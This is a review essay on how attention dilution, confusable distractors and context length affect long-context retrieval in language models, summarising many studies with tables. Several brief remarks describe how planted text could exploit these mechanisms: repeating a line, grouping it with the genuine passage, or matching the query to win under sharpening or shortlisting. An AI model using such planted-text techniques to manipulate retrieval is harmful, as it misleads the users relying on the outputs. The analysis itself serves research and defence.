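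### Copies and lookalikes

Confusable passages are harder to count when they resemble one another, as they often do. For example, contracts reuse standard clauses, and a search tool may return five versions of one news story. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) shows that copying distractors and making them more alike have opposite effects.

Adding a copy always takes attention from the target, because it adds a term to the softmax denominator. An attacker who repeats a planted line therefore gains a larger share of attention with each repetition, other things being equal. But for a fixed number of distractors, their combined weight tends to fall as their scores become more correlated. For example, a hundred distractors in ten groups, with scores that rise and fall together within each group, have fewer independent chances to produce an extreme score than a hundred unrelated ones.

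One correction is to divide each token's weight by the size of its group, so that eight copies count as one. Park proves that this only partly solves the problem, because an unusually high score within a group can still dominate. Averaging the scores within each group before the softmax removes those extremes too. In Park's model, this multiplies the lead that the target needs by √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. At a correlation of 0.5, the necessary lead falls by 29%. The proof assumes that the text is already sorted into the correct groups and that the target is in a group of its own.

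Park tried both corrections on 924 banking queries. Each context held customer questions of 77 kinds, and a sentence-comparison model supplied the scores. The figures below give the attention share of the questions that were of the same kind as the query:

| Context | Ordinary softmax | Divided by group size | Averaged within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question of each kind | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
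| Half the kinds copied eight times | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Half the kinds with eight different questions | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.440 |
| Four relevant questions instead of one | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.465 |
| Three distractors placed in the target's group | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.005 |

Averaging did best when the distractors came in varied groups. It did worse when several relevant questions shared a group, because it blended the best match with the others. When distractors were in the target's group, averaging almost erased the target. An attacker who could get planted text grouped with the right passage might exploit this.

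### Sharpening attention as the context grows

Another remedy is to multiply all of a head's scores by a number that grows with the length of the context. This widens every margin in proportion. It also takes the head outside the dispersion theorem, since the scores no longer have a fixed maximum. If the multiplier is c ln N, a margin of d becomes c d ln N, and the share formula turns into:

attention share = 1 / [1 + N^(1 − cd)]

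As long as cd is greater than 1, the share does not fall as N grows. In the example with a margin of 8, if the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 distractors, it is 1.5 at 32,000. The margin there is then 12, and the target's share is 0.84, compared with 0.09 without the multiplier.

Sharpening helps less against near-copies of the target. The target's margin over each one rises only from 1 to 1.5, so ten of them would still hold its share of attention down to 0.29. If a rival already outscores the target, sharpening widens the rival's lead. A planted passage that matches the query better than the genuine one would therefore gain from sharpening.

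Researchers also disagree about how fast the multiplier should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, studied a simplified model in which all tokens are about equally similar to one another. Attention spreads evenly over all tokens if the multiplier is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large. The boundary is proportional to ln n, where n is the number of tokens, which supports the rule used in Alibaba's Qwen models and in a method called SSMax. YaRN, a popular way to extend a model's context, in effect uses (ln n)² instead.

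Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to the attention scores. They count how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score, and prove that this count, not length alone, determines the right multiplier. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length, it predicted them best with a multiplier based on ln n raised to a power of about 2 to 2.5. When they let a small GPT model learn its own multipliers, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5. Qwen's built-in rule uses a power of 1, which was not the best choice in either case.

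Another drawback of using a single multiplier for the whole model is that heads do different jobs. A retrieval head should stay narrowly focused as the context grows, while a head that gathers information from the whole text needs to spread its attention. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, found both kinds in Llama-3-8B. One head's attention covered hundreds of tokens and widened with the context, while another's stayed on one or two. They therefore learned a separate multiplier and separate position-encoding settings for each head. On a set of long-context tests at 64,000 tokens, eight times the model's original limit, their method scored 51.9, compared with 12.8 for YaRN. The new position settings account for some of that gain.

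Even where sharpening attention works, it helps less as the text gets longer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models of 345 million parameters on contexts of 8,000 tokens. When the models had to find a particular entry among several similar ones, sharpening attention with a logarithmic multiplier raised accuracy from 4% to 97% at 32,000 tokens, but only from zero to 48% at 128,000. When they had to follow a chain of variables through the text, it raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 5% to only 18%.

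Bansal and colleagues also change what the head attends to, by briefly training a model's query weights on the text it has to process while leaving the keys and values unchanged. This can raise the margin for that particular text. It improved Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two sets of long-document tasks, but it requires extra computation for every new context.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

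Both sharpening and reducing N in the formula have been tested at very large scale. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters to process a collection of documents and output the code number of the one that answers a question. Training used 256 documents at a time. On web-search questions, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from a collection of 500, but 0.2% of the time from 10,000, which is about a million tokens. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same task.

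The researchers then examined layer 19, where the small model determines the first digit of its answer. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. Later layers still received a strong signal, but it came from a mixture of wrong documents.

Dilution was only part of the problem. At least one head in that layer gave the right document the top score on 51% of questions with 2,500 documents, but on only 8% with 10,000. At the larger size, then, every head scored some other document above the right one on most questions. For comparison, the team trained a conventional search model, which ranks documents by similarity and has no softmax over the collection to dilute. Its accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, because the larger collections contained more documents that were hard to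 tell from the right one.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried several changes to attention. One was a learned sink, an extra slot that absorbs attention when nothing matches well. Another multiplied scores by the logarithm of the collection's size. A third, document-level sparse attention, used the model's own scores in layer 16 to pick 256 documents, and let later layers attend only to those. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 documents:

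| Method | Web-search questions | Questions that combine two documents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Learned sink | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic multiplier | about 17% | 57% |
| Shortlist of 256 documents | 19% | 79% |
| Multiplier and shortlist | about 20% | about 73% |
| Conventional search model | 20% | 80% |

The shortlist cuts the number of documents by a factor of 39, which has the same effect in the share formula as adding 3.7 to the margin. The sink doesn't increase the margin, which probably explains why it barely helped.

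The multiplier raised the right document's share of attention in layer 19 from 0.0018 to only 0.019, while accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 17%. Either a model can answer correctly with far less than half of a layer's attention on the target, or most of the correct answers came from a few questions where the right document received a high share.

A shortlist can also leave out the passage that matters. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 questions that each needed two paragraphs, in contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy held steady up to 32,000 tokens, then fell from 65% to 57% at 512,000. They then used a keyword search to keep only the 16 best-matching paragraphs. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy was 71% on questions for which the search kept both necessary paragraphs, compared with 60% on the same questions with the full text. But the search missed one or both paragraphs for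 21% of questions, which eliminated nearly all the overall benefit. Keeping 192 paragraphs raised overall accuracy from 57% to 64%, but with only 100 questions, that gain could be due to chance.

A shortlist also doesn't protect against text that someone wrote to match the query. Such text is likely to be shortlisted, and it then competes with fewer passages.

Accuracy in long contexts depends more on how well the model ranks passages than on how narrowly it attends. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse designs that each limit attention to a fixed number of blocks of text. In both, attention stayed about equally concentrated as the context grew to 64,000 tokens. On the test with several similar entries, one design, HiLS, ranked the necessary block first in at least one part of the model 95.5% of the time at that length, and it answered 91% of questions correctly at 512,000 tokens. The other,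 Native Sparse Attention, ranked the block first only 5.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 2% by 128,000 tokens.

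## Is it length or competing content that causes errors?

Language models make more mistakes as their input grows, a decline often called context rot. The formula for attention shares allows two explanations, because each added token makes the context longer and may also compete with the right passage. Cutting any text should reduce errors if length causes them, but if competition causes them, a model could handle a very long context until a few passages in it resembled the right one.

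*Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software company Chroma, covers 18 models and gives some evidence that both length and competing content cause errors. In one needle-in-a-haystack test, models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text got longer. Adding one similar sentence, such as a professor's tip to write every day, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved accuracy. Chroma has no explanation for this, but length can't be the reason because shuffling didn't change it.

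In another test, the models had to copy up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, such as a single "apples" among thousands of "apple". Every model got worse as the text got longer. Length alone may not be the cause, because each extra "apple" also matches all the others, so the amount of competing content grew as fast as the length. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary either length or competing content while holding the other fixed.

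### Hiding the filler from attention

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove all competing content. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the evidence at the start of the context and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them.

They first used essays as filler and checked whether the models could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. However, the model recited the problems in a separate run, so it could retrieve the evidence when asked but may not have done so while solving them.

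The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler. Masking removes tokens from the softmax, so they get no attention and can't take any from the evidence. The question kept the position number it would have had with the filler in place. Attention scores in these models depend partly on how far apart two tokens are, so the only change from the short problem was the distance between the evidence and the question. The models still did much worse:

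| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Points lost with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

Du and colleagues concluded that length hurts performance even without distraction, but one of their own results makes this hard to accept as it stands. On the coding task, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces. Masking the filler should not have made the task harder, so the masking itself seems to have caused some of the loss.

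To separate out the effect of distance, another test put the spaces first and the evidence right next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Larger commercial models of the time lost much less. With the spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths, about 3 on coding and none on the sums.

Their remedy was to have the model recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recited evidence alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's maths accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is useful in practice, but it can't show whether length or competing content caused the errors, because the new prompt is both shorter and free of essays.

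### Leaving the filler visible

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu argues that masked filler is a poor control for length because it creates an input unlike anything in training. In ordinary text, when two tokens are 30,000 positions apart, the model can attend to all the tokens between them. Masking removes that access, and a failure under those conditions may have little to do with long documents. Liu therefore kept the filler visible and varied its content, while holding its length and the position of the evidence fixed.

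Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing, meaning more sentences about secret codes. In a third condition, Liu masked the neutral filler. Liu measured the loss in the right number's log-probability, in nats, compared with a context without filler. A loss of 1 nat means the number's probability fell by a factor of 2.7.

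These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with about 32,000 tokens:

| Filler | Median loss in nats | Probability of the right number divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Competing, visible | 4.76 | 117 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

The losses for neutral filler are for random numbers only, while the accuracies cover all three kinds of neutral filler. The bottom accuracy range covers lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Three of the other four models, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, also remained accurate with neutral filler, though Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had fallen to 0.91 accuracy by 2,048 tokens.

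The same text thus did almost no harm when the model could attend to it and halved accuracy when it couldn't. This is strong evidence against masking filler to measure the effect of length, at least for lookup tasks. Blank spaces were a poor control too. On multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral filler, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with spaces.

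That leaves the essays, which are ordinary text and also badly hurt the performance of the models Du and colleagues tested. Liu did not test visible filler on multiple-choice questions beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

### How much of the loss could any reader avoid?

The evidence that competing content causes errors is weaker than the table suggests. Liu drew the subjects of the competing sentences from only 51 nouns, so some of those sentences gave the river a different code. These conflicting sentences account for most of the loss in accuracy. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 or higher without a conflicting sentence and between 0.25 and 0.52 with at least one.

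But nothing in the text marks one of the river's codes as the right one. Ghaffari and colleagues' decoys had the same flaw. With k rivals, the best that any reader can do is to give each of the k + 1 codes an equal probability, which costs ln(k + 1) nats. Setting this minimum beside Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens gives:

| Rivals | Measured loss in nats | Smallest possible loss for a reader who can only guess |
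|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The model's loss was higher than necessary, presumably because it gave some codes more probability than others without good reason. Still, at least half of the loss was unavoidable in nearly every row. At 32,768 tokens, a context held about 50 rivals on average, so even a perfect guesser would have a loss of about 3.9 nats, compared with the model's 4.76.

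Sentences about other nouns make a fairer test because the question then has a right answer. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, they did little harm, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. Liu has no such figure for longer contexts because all of them contained at least one rival.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested models on 300 similar records, about 20,000 tokens in total. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made some errors, but their accuracy rose to 100% and 98.3%, respectively, when the other records had names almost identical to the target's. Passages that a person or a search engine would rate as more similar to the target therefore don't always cause more errors.

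### Does attention predict the errors?

Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, using the eight heads in each model that attended to it most when there was no filler. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of context length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

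Length varied only fourfold in this comparison, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so it had little chance to explain much of the variance. Attention explained more, largely because it fell when rivals were present. In contexts without rivals, where losses were small, it explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The results fit the softmax account, but they come from a single artificial task. They also can't show that lost attention caused the errors, because Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers.

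### Length and competition multiply

A better test of competition uses distractors that resemble the right passage without contradicting it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) asked questions from four standard collections and hid the Wikipedia passage with the answer among other passages of 100 to 150 tokens. The hard distractors were passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that did not contain the answer. The researchers mixed these with either a repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia passages, and varied the proportion of hard distractors at each context length.

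With nothing but the repeated sentence or nothing but hard distractors, accuracy on one collection, Natural Questions, was as follows:

| Model and filler | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated sentence | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, repeated sentence | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, hard distractors | 88.0% | 77.5% |

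Making the context 32 times longer lowered these models' scores by 2 points or less when the extra text was a repeated sentence, but by 10 to 20 points when it was confusable. Confusable text also did far more harm in a long context, where there was more of it. The share formula predicts this pattern, because added tokens have little effect in it unless each has appreciable weight.

The results extend Liu's to larger models, longer contexts and real questions, with two exceptions. Even with the repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 points and Llama-3.2-1B lost 20.5.

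### The first drop of ink

The title refers to what happened when hard distractors gradually replaced the filler sentence at 128,000 tokens:

| Hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |
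| Part of the total loss that came with the first 10% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

If every distractor were equally harmful, the values in the bottom row would be 0.10. (The paper quotes 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the accuracies it reports give that figure for Llama.) The effect also appeared for most other models, lengths and collections.

Gao and colleagues explain it with the share formula. Let p be the proportion of hard distractors, a the combined weight that the distractors would have if all were filler, and b their weight if all were hard, with the target's weight set to 1. Leaving out the question and instructions:

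attention share of the right passage = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)a + pb]

The denominator grows linearly with p, so its reciprocal is a convex curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Its steepness depends on the ratio b/a, the exponential of the difference between the two margins. In Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the margin was about 7 to 10 over the filler sentence and 2 to 3 over hard distractors. The average difference was 5.83, so a hard token had about 340 times the weight of a filler token. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they hold 97% of the distractors' total weight.

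By the same numbers, accuracy should fall far more sharply than it does in the table. With a ratio of 340, about 97% of the loss in attention should come with the first 10% of hard distractors, but only 50% to 63% of the loss in accuracy did. Models evidently answer many questions correctly with only a small share of attention on the right passage, as the retrieval tests with a million tokens also suggested.

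The "first drop" is also large, since a tenth of 128,000 tokens is roughly a hundred passages. With the first 1%, or about ten passages, Llama's score fell 1.5 points and Qwen3-Next's fell 3.5. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by a point, which is probably chance with 200 questions per test. In this setting, ten merely confusable passages lowered scores far less than a single contradictory sentence did for Liu's small models.

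Since the problem lies in the softmax, the researchers also tried to sharpen attention in Llama-3.1-8B by increasing all its attention scores by about 11%. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest the model had learned to work with its usual scores and needed training to adapt to new ones.

### Does it help to remove text?

If hard distractors cause most of the errors, removing them should help more than removing unrelated text. Gao and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by shortening two contexts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. The first began with 80% hard distractors and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only hard distractors. The second began with the opposite mix, and they removed only random passages.

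The two methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only when almost none remained. The researchers conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, unless it removes nearly every hard distractor.

This is difficult to reconcile with Liu's results. In the second context, accuracy rose as unrelated text was removed, even though the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. The convexity argument doesn't easily explain that rise either, because it gives unrelated text almost no weight.

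One likely reason is that random Wikipedia passages are not entirely neutral, since real text on any subject contains names, dates and places that could partly match a question. Liu's neutral filler contained no real documents, and the margins above are for the repeated sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% with the repeated sentence, but from 74.5% to 44.5% with random passages.

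The conclusion may also apply only to weaker models. With random passages only, Qwen3-Next-80B lost at most 2.5 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens on the three collections whose questions need one passage. Removing random passages could therefore have helped it very little on those collections, and the filtering test did not include this model.

In a further test, the researchers shortened the context while keeping the proportion of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three cases, and they attribute the gain to the shorter context. However, cutting the context to a fifth of its length while holding the proportion constant also removes four-fifths of the hard distractors, so reduced competition would explain the gain equally well.

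Holding both the number and the length of passages constant avoids that problem. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 excerpts of 50 words each, one of which held the answer. They then replaced 15 of the 19 hard distractors with excerpts that a keyword search had ranked much lower. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right answer:

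| Excerpts | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 19 hard distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 hard and 15 weak distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Competition clearly had some effect in Phi-2, since nothing else changed between the last two rows. Qwen's gain on this measure could be chance, though it also improved on two more lenient ones. Most of the loss remained in both models. It may have been caused by the four remaining hard distractors, as the convexity argument would predict, or by the number of excerpts. A test with 19 weak distractors would have helped to decide between these explanations.

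Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, ran the removal test on newer and stronger models. One set of questions, BABILong, hides simple facts about who went where in passages from old novels. Arjmandi cut each context to a quarter of its length in two ways, either by deleting the middle or by deleting only text that the answer didn't depend on:

| Model | Full context | Middle deleted | Only irrelevant text deleted |
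|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Deleting the middle preserved all the facts in fewer than 1% of cases, so the scores in that column provide almost no evidence about the effect of length. Removing only irrelevant text helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to the two stronger ones. Half of these inputs were shorter than about 7,000 tokens. On a second test, which involved following links through a network and had a median length of about 68,000 tokens, none of the four models improved reliably.

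### Problems that need several facts

Opus 4.7's score of 0.73 on BABILong leaves plenty of room for improvement, although Arjmandi considers the model to be at its ceiling. On questions that need one fact, Opus scored 1.00 both without any novel text and with 32,000 tokens of it. On questions that need two, such as where somebody took an object, it scored 0.90 without novel text and 0.40 with it. Deleting three-quarters of the context didn't improve the two-fact score, which was then 0.35. Each of these task scores comes from only 20 questions.

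In the other studies too, adding neutral text does little harm when a model has to find one fact, but the evidence doesn't support the same claim for reasoning over several. On questions that combine two passages, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 85% with 4,000 tokens of random Wikipedia text and 69% with 128,000, though it lost almost nothing on single-passage questions. Du and colleagues found large losses on maths and coding, while Liu found almost none on looking up a number. It isn't clear why the losses are larger for reasoning. Small losses of attention at each step may add up, or the first fact may be a poor cue for finding the second.

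Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are not immune. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added one of three things to problems from 11 test sets: a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to look relevant without helping. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as follows:

| Added text | Average of 11 tests | Questions that combine documents (MuSiQue) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) |
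|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 85.0 | 81.3 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| Relevant-looking passage | 48.0 | 37.4 | 83.2 |

The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst scores. Relevant-looking passages sharply lowered scores when the answer had to come from documents, but in maths, where the problem contains everything needed, they lowered scores no more than random text did.

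The researchers also sorted the added texts by their similarity to the question. Models were less accurate and reasoned for longer when the text was more similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were apparently not just working through more text. Lee and colleagues think the models mistook similar passages for useful ones and spent effort checking them. But the sorting mixed all three kinds of text, and the most similar group was probably mostly passages written to mislead. The kind of text, rather than its similarity to the question, may therefore explain part of the trend.

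In a separate test on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant figures added, a small reasoning model attended more to those figures when it got the answer wrong. This agrees with Liu's correlation and has the same weakness.

Training can reduce these errors. The researchers rewarded models for picking out useful information during their reasoning, as well as for correct answers. With relevant-looking distractors, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 33.4, while rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5. If length alone caused the errors, learning to pick out useful information should have made little difference.

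More recent models seem less sensitive to the kind of filler, though they still fail at long chains of facts. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on whether a chain of citations connects two scientific papers. The context contained all the necessary citations, padded with code, essays, books, Wikipedia text or unconnected groups of papers. The type of padding had no reliable effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell with longer chains. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov infer that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer.

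## What is copied when several passages match, or none does?

Contradictory passages make an unfair test when nothing marks one of them as right. Records that change over time make a fairer test. If a hospital chart lists a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, all three readings match the cue "blood pressure", but only the last is current.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of interference between such entries. In proactive interference, older entries make newer ones harder to retrieve, as when someone gives out an old phone number instead of the new one. In retroactive interference, newer entries make older ones harder to retrieve, as when someone who has used a new number for a year can't remember the old one.

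### Overwritten values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for proactive interference by giving them a stream of updates to 46 categories. The value of "visual art" might be Braque, then Pollock and finally seascape, with updates to other categories in between. Each category received between 3 and 400 values, and the model then had to give the last one for each.

Accuracy fell log-linearly, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. It fell more slowly for larger models. With 400 values per category, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest stayed fairly accurate. These tests ended in May 2025.

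People seem to cope with older material better than language models do. Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which recall of the newest item stopped getting worse after a certain amount of older material. The comparison is loose because few people could keep track of 46 changing values at all.

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to a limited capacity that resembles human working memory. The formula for attention shares suggests a simpler possibility. Suppose the last value has a margin of 3 over each old one (an invented figure). With N values in total, its share is 1 / [1 + (N − 1) exp(−3)]:

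| Values per category | Attention share of the last value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.06 |

This is an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle when plotted against the logarithm of N. An ordinary softmax with a fixed margin could therefore produce a roughly log-linear decline, though attention is not the same as accuracy.

More updates also make the context longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept all the updates in the context and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right almost every time when asked about two categories and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46.

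That rules out input length. But each of the two categories had at least 124 old values, and the model still nearly always picked the last value, so interference from old values alone can't explain the collapse. Having to give 46 answers at once must matter too.

The researchers also tried telling models to forget the earlier values. With 100 updates per category, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and wrong answers now clustered on the values just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange in the middle of the stream, in which the assistant appeared to have already answered the question, worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates with the exchange as it did on 30 to 45 without it. Unlike the plain instruction, the exchange apparently led the models to treat everything before it as already dealt with.

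Another option is to change the model. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a component that reduces attention to overwritten entries. It worked well for up to ten updates, but Xie tested it only on a toy model with 793,000 parameters.

### First value or last value?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare the two kinds of interference in 39 models. They asked for either the last value of each category, which tests proactive interference, or the first, which tests retroactive interference. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300 values, average accuracy fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the last.

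All 39 models did better on the first value than on the last. Chattaraj and Raj gave each model a score out of about 188 for each question, based on the area under its accuracy curve. The average gap between the two scores was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps. The gap varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for last values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0.

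The o1 result looks suspicious. Its score of 22.0 is what a model would get if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more, and OpenAI's o4-mini has the same score. Yet o1 found the first value every time, even among 300. If it did fail every time at ten values, the form of its answers seems a more likely cause than interference. In that case, the average gap is too large. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss, since it was the same in every model.

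In comparable experiments, people usually show the opposite pattern, in which new material disturbs old more than old disturbs new. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence in a transformer because every later token can attend to them. They call this explanation post hoc and did not examine attention.

Another possible reason is that "first" is easier to detect than "last". A token's residual stream can hold information only about the text up to that point. When the model processes "visual art: Braque", it can already register that this category has not come up before, but not whether another value will follow. Every old value was the latest when it appeared, so the model has to work out the order when it reaches the question.

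Chattaraj and Raj also report that larger models are better at resisting retroactive interference but not proactive interference. The evidence is weak because they had to estimate the sizes of commercial models. They list GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, at 1,760 billion parameters, the same as the full GPT-4.1. Wang and Sun found that larger open models did recall last values better.

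The errors themselves are more informative:

| Incorrect response | When asked for the first value | When asked for the last value |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Anything else | 3.3% | 1.6% |

When a model gave a wrong value, it had nearly always copied a real one from the wrong place in the stream. Invented values made up less than 1% of errors. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that values from outside a category's history became common once interference was severe.

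More than 97% of the wrong retrievals contained no sign of doubt. This figure seems to include responses that gave no value, which a user might notice. Those made up about 45% of errors. The other errors are harder to catch because an outdated blood pressure reading looks like a current one.

### A parallel with free recall

Induction heads are an obvious candidate mechanism, since they search for earlier matches and copy what followed. They also have a counterpart in a theory of human memory.

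In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model explains this with a mental context that changes a little with every word:

context after a word = ρ × previous context + β × context brought in by the word

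Here β sets how much each word changes the context, and ρ keeps the context at a constant size. Because the context changes gradually, neighbouring words become linked to similar contexts. Recalling one word brings back its context, which then cues its neighbours. The model recalls the list strictly in order when β is 1, but sometimes skips words, as people do, when β is about 0.7.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that these steps resemble the version of the induction circuit that uses positions. In the memory model, a word retrieves its old context, and that context then retrieves the next word, as the position does in the circuit.

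The researchers then fitted the memory model to the attention scores of heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were in the human range.

In most models, switching off the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model reduced the benefit of context more than switching off random heads. However, Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of these heads may matter more than their resemblance to human memory.

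### Which match wins?

The resemblance is much weaker in models' output. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings. People in a similar position tend to recall neighbours on both sides. Most of the language models favoured only the word right after the match, and Llama-3.1-8B showed hardly any preference.

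The softmax may explain some of this difference. Ji-An and colleagues fitted scores from before the softmax, which turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in attention.

One matching word was also a weak cue. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the word that followed the match a probability of 0.0017, below the 0.002 expected from an even guess among the 500 words. Even so, induction heads contributed to the preference. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, switching off 100 of them cut the following word's probability from about 0.04 to 0.014. Switching off 100 random heads raised it to 0.069, so some of those heads may normally suppress this kind of copying, as the suppression heads in GPT-2 do.

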